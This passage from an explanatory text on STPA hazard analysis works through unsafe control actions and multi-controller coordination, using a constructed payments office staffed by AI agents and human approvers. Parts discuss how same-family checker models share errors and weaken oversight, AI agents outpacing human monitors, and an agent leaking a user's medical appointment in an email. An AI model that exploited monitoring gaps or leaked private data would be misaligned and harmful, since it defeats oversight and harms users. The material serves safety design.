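Two controllers may have authority over the same resource. Leveson and Thomas see an advantage in letting several operators abort a dangerous operation without going through a chain of command. But each may assume another will act, or may act on a wrong guess about what the others are doing. A single chain of command makes responsibilities clearer, but it is slower, and the top controller depends on the one in the middle.

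In the payments office, the two approvers share a row of the table, as the pilots share a box. This is convenient for a first version but hides the possibility that one approver lifts a freeze the other has just imposed. If the office lets them act separately, the analysts should give each a box, with a sideways arrow for what they tell each other. Agents can conflict in the same way. If the office let the checking agent reverse suspicious changes to bank details, it and the records agent could keep overwriting each other's work. The diagram should then show an arrow from each agent to the supplier records. Kopeikin's 2024 thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, develops a procedure for finding dangerous combinations of controllers' actions.

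Authority can also move while the system is running. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) sorts transfers between people and machines into four types, by who initiates them and who ends up in control. Either the person or the machine can hand control over, and either can take it. The paper calls a transfer an override when the controller that initiates it also receives control. A freeze is an override by this definition, because an approver takes over the payments agent's decision on whether a batch may leave.

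*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) separates how authority is allocated during operation from structural limits on what each team member may do. Permanent limits belong in every version of the diagram, while an arrow for temporary authority needs a label stating when it applies. If a transfer of authority changes many arrows at once, it may be easier to draw one diagram for normal work and another for a freeze.

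The transfer is also a control action and needs feedback, so that both sides know who is in charge. According to McDermott and Folds, the two sides may also have to tell each other the intent, the rules, the current plan, and their capabilities and limitations. An approver who goes home during a freeze should tell the other approver why the freeze began and what has to happen before anyone lifts it, details that an arrow marked only "hand over" could easily leave out.

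### A checking agent built on the same model

The records agent and the checking agent have different jobs, so they get separate boxes even if the same AI model runs both. The diagram may then make them look more independent than they are. Suppose each agent misses one forged request in 100. As with the tank's relief valve and alarm, multiplying the two rates to get one in 10,000 is correct only if the errors are independent. If both agents miss the same forgeries, one in 100 gets through, the same as without the checking agent.

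Designers can choose how closely related the two models are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) distinguishes self-verification, verification by another model of the same family, and verification by a model of a different family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This rate was substantially higher for models with the same developer or base architecture, which favours a checker from another family. It was also higher for more accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If an office upgraded both agents, they might therefore make fewer errors overall but have a larger share of them in common.

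Models from different suppliers are only partly independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some of this correlation may come from the questions, because an event that nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But the paper puts the usual correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, so surprising events probably don't explain all of it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that several AI judges may all respond to the same misleading feature, in which case adding more judges would not expose the error.

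There is still some evidence for using other models as checkers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 generated candidate answers to the questions in seven benchmarks. On all seven, choosing among the candidates by consensus across models from other families gave better results than letting DeepSeek-V3.2 judge its own candidates. However, the study compared a panel with a single judge, so part of the gain may have come from the number of models rather than their variety. Benchmark questions with known answers are also quite different from forged letters about bank accounts.

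Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. A model shared by several agents is a similar hidden link, so analysts have to record it deliberately. They can write the model's name in each agent's box, or draw the firm that supplies it as an outside input to every agent that uses it. The second option takes more space but also shows that a faulty update could reach several agents at once.

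The diagram should also show where the checking agent gets its information. In the payments office, it reads the supplier records, which the records agent has already changed. If it doesn't see the original request, it may be unable to tell that the request was forged, even if it uses an excellent model from another developer.

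## Finding the unsafe actions of each controller

The control structure shows which commands, or control actions, each controller in the payments office can give. In the third step of STPA, the analysts ask when each control action would lead to a hazard and record the answers as unsafe control actions (UCAs).

### Four ways an action can be unsafe

Leveson and Thomas point out that engineers would never build in a command that was always unsafe. A command becomes unsafe in a particular context, and the analysts look for four kinds of mistake:

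- The controller withholds a command that the situation requires.
- The controller gives a command that the situation makes dangerous.
- The controller gives a suitable command too early, too late or out of order.
- The controller stops a command too soon or keeps it up too long.

An aircraft's braking computer might fail to brake after landing, or it might brake during take-off, brake several seconds late, or release the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. Analysts also check any amount or direction in a command, because the computer might brake at the right moment but too weakly, or on only one side.

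Duration matters only for commands that continue over time. The office's approvers give one command to freeze payments and another to lift the freeze, so if a freeze lasts too long, they lifted it too late. Some constructed UCAs for these two commands are:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Constraint on the approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | **UCA-1:** The approvers do not freeze payments when the next batch includes an unconfirmed account [H-1] | They must freeze payments when the next batch includes an unconfirmed account |
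| Given | **UCA-2:** The approvers freeze payments when every waiting payment is due and goes to a confirmed account [H-2] | They must not freeze payments when every waiting payment is due and goes to a confirmed account |
| Wrong time | **UCA-3:** The approvers freeze payments after a batch that includes an unconfirmed account has left [H-1] | They must freeze payments before such a batch leaves |
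| Wrong time | **UCA-4:** The approvers lift a freeze more than TBD minutes after settling the problem that prompted it [H-2] | They must lift a freeze within TBD minutes of settling the problem |

The right-hand column turns each UCA round to give a constraint on one controller, rather than on the whole office.

The analysts list a UCA even if a safeguard might prevent the harm. The bank might query a suspicious payment, but UCA-1 stays on the list because in the worst case the bank notices nothing. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the method to a developer of advanced AI, likewise considers causes and existing safeguards only later. It found several UCAs for each control action it examined.

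Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete. This covers only the types, and analysts still have to think of the contexts. Early applications of STPA did not ask whether a command might last too long, according to Thomas's doctoral thesis at MIT, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2013). That question was added to the list in 2011, after his more systematic procedure found hazardous actions that earlier work had missed.

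### Writing an unsafe control action

A well-formed UCA has five parts. In UCA-1, the source is the approvers, the type is "do not", the control action is "freeze payments", the context is "when the next batch includes an unconfirmed account", and the linked hazard, given in brackets, is H-1.

The context is the part analysts most easily get wrong. In one of Thomas's examples, a space station's robotic arm "captures space vehicle too early". An engineer can't do much with this description, because it leaves out what would make the capture too early. Thomas rewrites it as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which a designer can prevent in several ways.

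A first draft for the payments office might be "The payments agent releases a payment too early". A better version is "The payments agent releases a payment after the supplier's account has changed and before an approver has confirmed the new account [H-1]". The constraint is that the agent must not release a payment between those two events. The better version describes the earlier example, in which an account changed at 10:05 and a batch left at 10:15.

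Analysts also sometimes write the outcome where the context should be, as in "The payments agent releases a payment and a fraudster receives it". This doesn't show when the agent should have withheld the payment. Another mistake is writing a belief, as in "The payments agent releases a payment when it wrongly believes that the account is confirmed". The belief is a possible cause, which belongs in the fourth step. Including it here would rule out other causes, such as an agent that knows the account is unconfirmed and pays anyway.

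### Listing every context

An analyst who only thinks about each command may overlook a context. Thomas reduces this risk by splitting the context into variables, listing every combination of their values, and having engineers judge each one.

The variables come from the hazards. His example is a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, where the hazard is irradiating the wrong part of the patient. That hazard gives two variables, the area the beam is about to hit and the areas it must not hit. The analysts can break these down further, because the area the beam will hit depends on the patient's position, which depends on the position of the table and how the patient is lying on it.

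For the constructed office, the command to analyse is "release payment", the part of releasing a batch that concerns a single invoice. H-1 gives the variable of whether the account is confirmed. The analysts would probably also want to know whether a freeze is in force and whether the invoice matches an order that the company placed. Neither of the existing hazards covers paying an invoice for goods that nobody ordered. Leveson and Thomas advise that if an important UCA leads to no listed hazard, the analysts should consider adding one:

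- **H-3:** The office pays an unmatched invoice, or pays during a freeze [L-1].

The matching constraint, **SC-5**, is that the office must not pay an unmatched invoice or pay during a freeze.

In Thomas's notation, a hazardous control action consists of a source controller, a type, a control action and a context. The type is either "provided" or "not provided", and the context gives each variable one value. The combination must lead to a hazard to qualify. A program can generate all the combinations, and engineers then delete those that lead to no hazard.

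The invoice may be matched, unmatched or unknown, the account may be confirmed, unconfirmed or unknown, and a freeze may or may not be in force. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts. Since the agent can release or withhold the payment in each, the engineers have 36 combinations to judge. The table shows the hazardous ones for an invoice whose payment date has arrived:

| Invoice matched | Account confirmed | Hazardous with no freeze | Hazardous during a freeze |
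|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Withholding [H-2] | Releasing [H-3] |
| Yes | No | Releasing [H-1] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |
| Yes | Unknown | Releasing [H-1] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |
| No | Yes | Releasing [H-3] | Releasing [H-3] |
| No | No | Releasing [H-1, H-3] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |
| No | Unknown | Releasing [H-1, H-3] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |
| Unknown | Yes | Releasing [H-3] | Releasing [H-3] |
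| Unknown | No | Releasing [H-1, H-3] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |
| Unknown | Unknown | Releasing [H-1, H-3] | Releasing [H-1, H-3] |

Releasing is hazardous in 17 contexts and withholding in the remaining one. The analysts can condense the table into four UCAs:

- **UCA-5:** The payments agent releases a payment when the invoice is unmatched or its status is unknown [H-3].
- **UCA-6:** The payments agent releases a payment when the account is unconfirmed or its status is unknown [H-1].
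- **UCA-7:** The payments agent releases a payment during a freeze [H-3].
- **UCA-8:** The payments agent withholds a payment that has reached its payment date when the invoice is matched, the account is confirmed and no freeze is in force [H-2].

The "unknown" values don't strictly follow the rule that a context should describe the true state, because an account is really either confirmed or not. Without them there would be eight contexts, and releasing would be hazardous in seven. They are worth including because the agent has to do something while it waits for an answer, and in the worst case the answer will be no.

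### Conflicts and missing information

The single entry for withholding depends on a decision by the office. A supplier with a matched invoice and a confirmed account is still owed its money during a freeze, so withholding the payment leads to H-2 and releasing it leads to H-3. The same is true of a genuine supplier whose new account nobody has confirmed yet.

Thomas gives a formal test for such conflicts. A conflict exists when giving a command and withholding it are both hazardous in the same context, because the controller's rule would have to both forbid and require the command. He prefers to remove the conflict by changing the design, and otherwise to accept the lesser hazard.

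The constructed office takes the second course because a late payment is easier to correct than a payment to a fraudster. The payments agent must withhold payment whenever there is doubt, and the approvers must keep the delay short by promptly confirming accounts and lifting freezes.

Thomas found more serious conflicts when he analysed the command to close a valve on a nuclear plant's main steam line. Three of his four variables were a ruptured tube and leaks in two pipes, and the fourth was whether the other cooling systems were adequate. Closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous in seven of the 16 contexts. All seven combined a rupture or leak with inadequate cooling from the other systems. After he consulted nuclear engineers and regulators, it appeared that earlier safety analyses might not have considered these contexts for that valve. Existing controllers did not take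 the other cooling systems into account and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. The plant was a generalised design, and Thomas wanted specialists to review his assumptions, but the table showed possible conflicts that the valve's designers needed to address.

The analysts can also use the contexts to check the control structure, because a controller can't avoid a hazardous context unless it knows every variable in it. The payments agent has to know whether each invoice matches an order. Nothing in the control structure gives it this information, and no controller has the job of matching invoices to orders. The analysts need to return to the second step and assign the job, perhaps to the planning agent. UCA-1 reveals a similar gap, since the approvers get no feedback about what the next batch contains.

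A full table can still omit a variable nobody thought of, such as whether an invoice has already been paid. Suppose a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The second copy matches a real order, the account is confirmed and no freeze is in force, so according to the table the agent should pay it again. Thomas acknowledges that his method relies on people to identify the right variables.

### Keeping the table small

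The number of contexts grows quickly because each added variable multiplies it by the number of values that variable can take. If the office added two variables, whether it had already paid the invoice and whether the amount was correct, each with the values yes, no and unknown, the 18 contexts would become 162.

Thomas describes several ways to keep the work manageable. The most useful is to choose broad variables. His analysis of a train's doors has one variable for an emergency, defined as anything that requires an evacuation, instead of separate ones for fire, smoke and toxic gas. The door controller has to respond to all three in the same way, so the analyst can distinguish between them later.

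Analysts can also divide a continuous quantity into a few ranges. For the doors, it matters only whether the train is moving, not how fast. The ranges have to cover every possibility, including ones that are easy to miss, such as a partly open door between "open" and "closed".

One row can stand for many contexts when some variables do not affect whether the action is hazardous. For example, if the train is moving, keeping the doors closed is not hazardous whatever the values of the other three variables, so one row replaces eight. Thomas reduces a table of 16 contexts to six rows this way. In the payments office, UCA-7 also covers several contexts, because releasing a payment during a freeze is hazardous whatever the state of the invoice and the account.

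For larger tables, the engineers can write general rules and have software fill in the rows. One rule for the nuclear plant is that closing the valve while the other cooling is inadequate risks overheating the reactor. The software also reports any rows that no rule covers and any where rules conflict. Thomas has built tables with hundreds of rows from a few such rules. The engineers need to review only the rules, but an error in one of them can affect many rows.

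### A freeze that arrives too late

The 18-context table leaves out timing, so Thomas adds two columns for whether the command would be hazardous in each context if it came too early or too late. For example, opening the doors of a stopped train in an emergency is the right action, but opening them late is hazardous.

In the constructed office, a freeze takes effect 40 minutes after the checking agent raises an alert, and a batch of 15 payments leaves every 15 minutes. Three batches leave before the freeze if the first goes out less than 10 minutes after the alert, and two leave otherwise. That is 45 or 30 payments, with an average of 40 if alerts come at random times. If a payment that had already left prompted the alert, it is too late to stop that one as well.

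This is UCA-3. The approvers gave the right command, but too late for those batches. The fourth step is to find out why the freeze takes 40 minutes.

A shorter delay would let fewer payments through, but even a 15-minute delay would always let one batch through. To stop a suspicious batch reliably, the office would have to show each batch to the checking agent before release, then hold it for at least 40 minutes after the check so that a freeze could take effect. Every payment would then leave later, which could itself lead to H-2 unless the office prepared the batches earlier.

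Timing matters more when people oversee agents that work faster than they do. The number of batches that go out during a delay is roughly the delay divided by the interval between batches. Faster agents shorten the interval, but people still need time to read an alert, investigate and decide. If the payments agent released a batch every minute, all 600 of the day's payments would go out during the 40-minute delay. A context table that left out timing would look the same for either speed.

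Carlucci and colleagues list as a hazard that an AI company's agents may act faster than its staff can detect and stop them. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough, given how fast the agents act. They also report that Anthropic and OpenAI describe reviewing an agent's work after its session has ended, so a warning may arrive after the company has accepted the code. One of the unsafe control actions they identify is that safety staff shut down an AI system after it has produced harmful output.

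Their constraint requires the delay in detecting and intervening to be shorter than the AI's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, so nobody could test it as written. It would be clearer to compare the delay with the time before the agent's next action that could cause harm. If the overseers fall behind, the proposed remedy is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until they catch up.

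### Agents with general tools

So far, the analysts have worked through a fixed list of commands. An agent that can run programs or browse the web has no such list, since it can use one tool to do an unlimited number of things. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents, but only to those with a specific task. They argue that an agent with a wide scope is hard to secure because precise safety requirements for it are hard to state. Their example is a calendar agent with only three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email.

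For a more general agent, the analysts have to group its possible actions by effect. This extends Thomas's advice to describe a command only in enough detail to show whether it would violate a safety constraint. Suppose the constructed office let the records agent write and run its own programs. The analysts couldn't list every program it might write, but they could sort the programs by whether they move money, change suppliers' details, send messages outside the office, alter another agent's instructions, or only read data. They could then treat each group as a control action and check it for the four types of mistake.

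The grouping would quickly show that the records agent should never move money, because it has no responsibility for payments. If its programs could reach the bank, the control structure would be missing an arrow from the records agent to the payments.

Doshi and colleagues propose labels that could support this kind of grouping. Each tool would need labels showing whether it can read, write or execute, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output can be trusted. The labels help only if they are accurate, and Doshi and colleagues note that those on tools from an open market would have to be verified somehow.

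Very broad groups produce vague UCAs. Carlucci and colleagues treat "execute shell commands" as one control action, though an agent can use these text commands to do almost anything on a computer. The corresponding UCA is the agent running commands beyond the scope of its task. This covers many accidents but gives a designer little idea of what to check before a command runs. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), an evaluation of AI agents, found that unsafe behaviour with file and code-execution tools often came from running commands or changing files without checking the context. Deleting a folder might be routine in one project and disastrous in another, and a group called "delete files" would cover both.

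Grouping can also miss harm that comes from a sequence of actions. In the example from Doshi and colleagues, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a meeting with a colleague. The calendar agent moves the meeting and mentions the appointment in an email to the colleague explaining the change. The agent is supposed to read the calendar, change events and send emails, but here it leaks private information by carrying it from one step into another. An analyst who considered each group separately could overlook this. Actions by different controllers can also be hazardous only in combination, and finding those combinations takes a further procedure.

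Some actions will belong to several groups or to none. A program that corrects a supplier's address might also overwrite the supplier's account number, and an agent may cause an effect that the analysts never considered. The analysts can add a group for everything else and have the software refuse any action in it, but the software must then recognise an action's effect before it happens. This may be very difficult for a program that the agent has just written.

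The office could avoid much of this difficulty by giving the records agent a single tool for changing bank details instead of the ability to run programs. The agent could then do less, but the analysts could check every command available to it.

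## Finding unsafe combinations when several controllers share a task

Restricting each agent to a few commands makes its own unsafe actions easier to list, but some hazards arise only from the actions of two controllers together. In one example, a payment left the office at 10:15, ten minutes after the records agent had changed the supplier's account. An unsafe combination of control actions (UCCA) is a set of actions by two or more controllers that are hazardous together, though each may be safe alone. Two MIT doctoral theses extended STPA to cover this kind of shared control.

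### What an analysis of one controller can miss

The third step partly covered this payment under UCA-6 (paying an unconfirmed account). But the resulting constraint applies only to the payments agent, which doesn't find out about the change. An analyst could also write UCA-6 assuming that a supplier needs confirmation only once, and overlook that every change of account cancels it. Whether the account is confirmed depends on the order in which three controllers act, and UCA-6 mentions only one of them.

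The context for one controller's action includes the other controllers' actions. For example, if one approver ignores an alert, this is hazardous only if the other approver ignores it too. Analysts could add a variable to the context table for every action of every other controller. But Thomas's procedure derives the variables from the hazards, so it doesn't prompt analysts to consider each of the other controllers in turn.

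Analysts using ordinary STPA sometimes find such problems anyway. In an example from Kopeikin and colleagues, an automated fleet controller proposes plans for drones and a human operator approves them. The operator may approve a plan too late, when it no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the fleet controller revises its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing the next one. A faster fleet controller might look like an improvement on its own, but it could make this problem worse.

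Leveson's account of accident causes in *Engineering a Safer World* includes coordination among controllers. But Johnson wrote in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017) that safety analysts still had little guidance for examining it. His extension, STPA-Coordination, looks at how controllers coordinate and what can go wrong when they do. Andrew Kopeikin's later extension, STPA-Teaming, starts from the possible combinations of actions, which are easier to show on a small case.

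### Three actions in the payments office

This example uses three actions that affect one supplier in the constructed office. The records agent changes the supplier's bank details (C), an approver confirms the account on file (V), and the payments agent pays an invoice (P). An approver had confirmed the old details before any of these actions. Each action may occur or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

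Four of the eight combinations include no payment, so they can't lead to H-1, paying an unconfirmed account. They can lead to H-2 if a payment is due, but the analysts have already considered withheld payments. If P occurs alone or with V, the money goes to the old account, which is confirmed. If C occurs before P and V doesn't occur, the office pays an account that nobody has confirmed. This is the only unsafe combination the analysts can identify without knowing when the approver acted.

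In the last combination all three actions occur, and two of their six possible orders are unsafe:

| Order | Where the money goes | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| C-V-P | To the new account, after an approver has confirmed it | Yes |
| C-P-V | To the new account, before an approver has confirmed it | No |
| V-C-P | To the new account, though the approver confirmed the old one | No |
| V-P-C | To the old account | Yes |
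| P-C-V | To the old account | Yes |
| P-V-C | To the old account | Yes |

V-C-P is the easiest to overlook, because an approver did phone the supplier and the payment did come after the call. The analysts can record the results as two UCCAs:

- **UCCA-1:** The records agent changes a supplier's account and the payments agent then pays it, while no approver confirms it [H-1].
- **UCCA-2:** The records agent changes a supplier's account and the payments agent then pays it, while an approver confirms the account only before the change or after the payment [H-1].

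Counting every order of every combination gives 16 sequences: one with no actions, three with one action, six with two and six with three. Three are unsafe (C-P, C-P-V and V-C-P) because a payment follows a change with no confirmation in between. A designer can use this rule instead of the list, and it also covers longer sequences, such as those with a second change after the approver has confirmed the first.

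The letters treat each action as instantaneous, but a phone call takes time. Suppose the supplier really changes its bank, and an approver phones at 10:00 to read the new details back. At 10:05, during the call, the records agent acts on a forged request and changes the account again. The approver marks the account on file as confirmed at 10:08, and the next batch leaves at 10:15. The actions finish in the order change, confirmation, payment, which the table lists as safe. But the supplier confirmed the details on file at 10:00, and the money goes to the forged account. To exclude this case, the rule has to require a confirmation that began after the latest change.

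### Listing the combinations

STPA-Teaming has separate lists for these two kinds of problem. Kopeikin and colleagues start from the four types of UCA and combine the first two, giving a command and withholding it, into one list. If two controllers can each give two commands, this list has 2⁴ = 16 rows, one for each combination of commands given and withheld. In the first row, neither controller gives either command, and in the last, both give both. For each row, the analysts look for a context in which that combination would lead to a hazard.

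The other list covers timing and duration. Each command has a start and an end, and each row places one of these events before an event from the other command, such as "the first controller ends its action before the second starts". The start or end of one command can be paired with the start or end of the other in four ways, and either event can come first, which gives eight rows. The forged account above belongs to this list because the change happened between the start and the end of the confirmation.

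The give-or-withhold list grows quickly, since *n* actions have 2ⁿ combinations. The control structure of the payments office has eight control actions, and so 256 combinations, if the two approvers count as one controller and a policy counts as one action. If each approver has a separate box, there are 12 actions and 4,096 combinations. These counts don't include different orderings of the actions.

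Kopeikin's thesis therefore introduces an algorithm that uses abstraction to limit the number of combinations, and software can do part of the work. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, a NASA account of the research by Neogi, Graydon and colleagues, describes how the MIT team used both scoping and abstraction to list, refine, prune and rank the combinations. Scoping means limiting the analysis to part of the problem. For example, the three-action example left out freezes, policy and the assignment of work, which reduced 256 combinations to eight.

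Abstraction means describing several combinations as one. In the constructed office, suppose the next batch includes an unconfirmed account and no freeze is yet in force. Each approver can impose a freeze, lift one, do both or do neither, so there are 16 combinations. The analysts can begin by considering only what the approvers do between them:

| The approvers between them | Combinations covered | Result |
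|---|---|---|
| Nobody freezes, nobody lifts | 1 | Hazardous [H-1] |
| Nobody freezes, someone lifts | 3 | Hazardous [H-1] |
| Someone freezes, nobody lifts | 3 | Safe if the freeze comes in time |
| Someone freezes, someone lifts | 9 | Depends on who acts and when |

Only the last group needs a closer look. If the approvers have the same powers, swapping their names makes no difference, which reduces the nine combinations to five.

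One of these five is a conflict that the single-controller analysis made more likely. The first approver freezes payments because of one suspicious account, and the second approver freezes them because of another. The second approver resolves the problem with the second account and promptly lifts the freeze, as the constraint derived from UCA-4 requires. The payments agent then pays the first account, which is still unconfirmed, so following the constraint helped cause the hazard. A better constraint would cover every outstanding reason for the freeze, whichever approver had it.

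Grouping can also hide a hazard if the analysts don't know which differences matter. Suppose the office ran five identical payments agents, any of which could pay a particular invoice. Each agent either pays or doesn't, so there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If the analysts divided these into "nobody pays" and "someone pays", the second group would contain 31 combinations. Exactly one agent pays in five of these, and in the other 26 the office pays the invoice at least twice. The analysts would need three groups: no payment, one payment and more than one.

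Neogi and colleagues mention that, as a partial safeguard, analysts can refine the groups by considering the specific ways controllers interact. This can recover unsafe combinations that the abstraction hid.

### From a combination to its causes

Kopeikin and colleagues define nine of these interactions, a few of which came up with the control structure. The full list is below, with constructed examples of how each could contribute to a hazard in the payments office or a variant of it:

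| Interaction | Meaning | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers side by side adjust to one another | The records agent changes an account without telling the payments agent |
| Mutually closing control loops | One controller completes another's control loop | An approver rejects an account, but the records agent never hears of it and leaves the forged details on file |
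| Cognitive alignment | Controllers have compatible process models | An approver assumes that the payments agent waits after a change, but the agent doesn't know about the change |
| Shared authority | Several controllers may act on the same thing | Each approver leaves an alert for the other |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands its authority to another | An approver hands over a half-finished confirmation, and the other marks it as complete |
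| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during operation | The planning agent may confirm small changes at month-end, and goes on doing so afterwards |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who directs whom changes | The checking agent takes charge of the payments agent, but the planning agent keeps assigning it work |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave | A new payments agent starts without the list of confirmed accounts |
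| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers open and close | An approver freezes payments while the link to the payments agent is down |

To explain a UCCA, analysts first look inside each controller for causes that could have led it to decide on its part of the combination. They then look for causes in the interactions between controllers, and finally for other causes, such as a command that doesn't arrive or a process that doesn't respond to it. The second step is the main addition to ordinary STPA, and the treatment of command paths, feedback paths and the process itself is largely unchanged.

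The same combination of actions can need different remedies, depending on its cause. In UCCA-2, the approver might have confirmed the old account because the notice of the change was late, which would be a connectivity problem. If the notice arrived on time but the approver took it to refer to an earlier change, the problem would be one of cognitive alignment, and a faster connection wouldn't solve it.

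The procedure also covers gaps in authority, where nobody is authorised to take a necessary action, and overlaps, where more than one controller is. Another category is a mismatch, which Neogi and colleagues describe as one party having the authority to act while another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party must therefore monitor the party that acts. In the payments office, the payments agent releases the money, but the approvers are responsible for limiting the harm if it goes to the wrong account.

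Neogi and colleagues report a simulation by Amy Pritchett's group at Pennsylvania State University, in which several controllers ran a day of 60 delivery flights with five electric drones. One drone had a failing battery that would eventually leave it unable to finish a flight. The researchers tried several forms of monitoring, and none detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy depended on how information was spread across the team and when the monitoring took place, and every form added to the controllers' workload. A designer who tries to correct a mismatch by telling the responsible party to watch more closely therefore gives that party more work, and the monitoring may still come too late.

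### What the applications of STPA-Teaming found

Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a design in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together. He found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis is likely to find something new anyway, especially if the analyst knows what the first one contained. A stronger test would have separate teams analyse the same system at the same time, some with the extension and some without.

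In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* (2024), Bishop applied both ordinary STPA and STPA-Teaming to an early concept for linking aircraft by laser. The aircraft must point their beams accurately at one another while they move, so each depends on what the others do. The loss she analysed was a failure of communication rather than an injury, and she traced it to faults in single components, unsafe decisions within one controller, and poor coordination between controllers. Her analysis is evidence that someone other than Kopeikin can use STPA-Teaming, though Leveson supervised both theses. It wasn't designed to measure how much STPA-Teaming adds to ordinary STPA.

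The search for causes is also less systematic than the search for combinations. Software can generate all 16 rows of a table, but an analyst still has to think of causes such as a late notice or a misunderstood confirmation. Neogi and colleagues reported that analysts still rely on rules of thumb to get from a combination to new scenarios. They thought a generic template of a collaborative control structure would help.

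### Examining the coordination itself

Johnson argues that when separate decision-makers depend on one another, safety results partly from their coordination, so analysts should examine that coordination directly. His method, STPA-Coordination, adds steps to STPA for tracing how flawed coordination leads to unsafe control. To guide analysts, it provides four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

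*Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) emphasises that coordination is more than communication. In the constructed office, the records agent might immediately notify the payments agent of every change, but the two would not be coordinating if nobody had decided whether payments should then wait. They could also coordinate without exchanging messages if the records agent changed accounts only after the last batch of the day and the approvers confirmed the changes before the first batch next morning.

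An analyst can use the distinction between missing and inadequate coordination in the same way, to determine whether the designer has to create an arrangement or repair an existing one. Coordination between the records agent and the payments agent is missing, because the control structure has no path for one to learn of the other's changes. The two approvers may have a rule for sharing alerts, but if the rule is "whoever is free takes it" and both are busy, their coordination is inadequate.

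The analyst then goes through the elements for each relationship. Some constructed questions for the payments office are:

| Element | Question |
|---|---|
| Authority | May the payments agent refuse an invoice that the planning agent has assigned? |
| Communication | Does the payments agent receive notice of a changed account before the next batch? |
| Feedback | Do the approvers find out whether the payments agent has obeyed a freeze? |
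| Predictability | Can an approver tell whether the agent will finish a batch it has started when a freeze arrives? |
| Common understanding | Does "confirmed" refer to the supplier or to a particular account number? |

The answers expose faults that the list of combinations doesn't. For example, the approvers' row in the control structure includes no acknowledgement of a freeze, so the approvers might believe that payments have stopped when the command never arrived. But these questions wouldn't lead an analyst straight to V-C-P. The two extensions therefore complement each other, because one starts from what the controllers do and the other from the arrangements between them.

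Johnson tried his approach on two cases. In the first, he analysed unmanned aircraft joining military and civil flight operations and compared his results with an official hazard analysis and its requirements. In the second, he used CAST-Coordination, a version for investigating accidents, to study a 2003 friendly-fire incident involving a Patriot missile in Iraq, and compared his results with the official reports. In both cases he found causes or hazardous scenarios beyond those in the official documents and made additional recommendations. He judged the results promising, though he was evaluating his own method.

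Others have since applied STPA-Coordination to new designs. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design*, Pennington analysed a "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that supports a crewed one. She produced 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. Pennington and her co-authors reported that modelling such an analysis in systems-engineering software took 54 hours, and that the later steps required more creativity and knowledge of the system. In *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination*, Matarazzo (2025) derived 139 design constraints from a single relationship between a higher and a lower controller in an autonomous space system. In *Model-Based Approach*, Shea matched the method's outputs to the requirements of the US military's system-safety standard, which could make them easier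 to use in procurement.

The method produces a lot of material from a small part of a system, but these figures don't establish how many of the constraints were necessary or how many an analyst would have found with ordinary STPA. A design team would have to review all 139 constraints, and there would be more if the team examined every relationship in the same detail.

### A drone swarm in Norway

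In a more practical application, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment runs a course for operators of its Valkyrie drone swarm. The five-day course consists of a day and a half in the classroom, one day on a simulator and two and a half days of flying. Trainees alternate between two roles while managing up to three drones. The mission operator gives the drones tasks and monitors what they find, and the vehicle operator looks after launches, landings and batteries. The drones can avoid collisions and land by themselves, and have fallback procedures for when they lose contact.

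*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to what happened on the course, drawing on the approach in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected voice logs, system messages, observers' notes and debriefings. The reported results come from two sessions on 1 February 2024. Gusts interrupted one, and the trainees completed the other in poor visibility under low cloud.

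The researchers defined the losses and hazards, and drew a control structure that included the two operators, the drones, their automated functions and the instructor. They then looked for unsafe control actions under each of the nine elements, and derived loss scenarios and constraints. They also drew the work as a network of jobs, such as tracking or battery management, linked by flows of information, commands or coordination. This was meant to reveal bottlenecks that a diagram of people and machines might not show.

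They describe three main problems:

- Operators sometimes mistook a command for a suggestion from a colleague, or the reverse, particularly when they were switching roles. This delayed some tasks.
- Automatic announcements such as "new detection" could overwhelm an operator who was handling several drones, who then missed cues or responded late.
- Operators were unsure which sensors the drones would give priority to and whether a drone would continue with a task, although the fallback procedures worked reliably.

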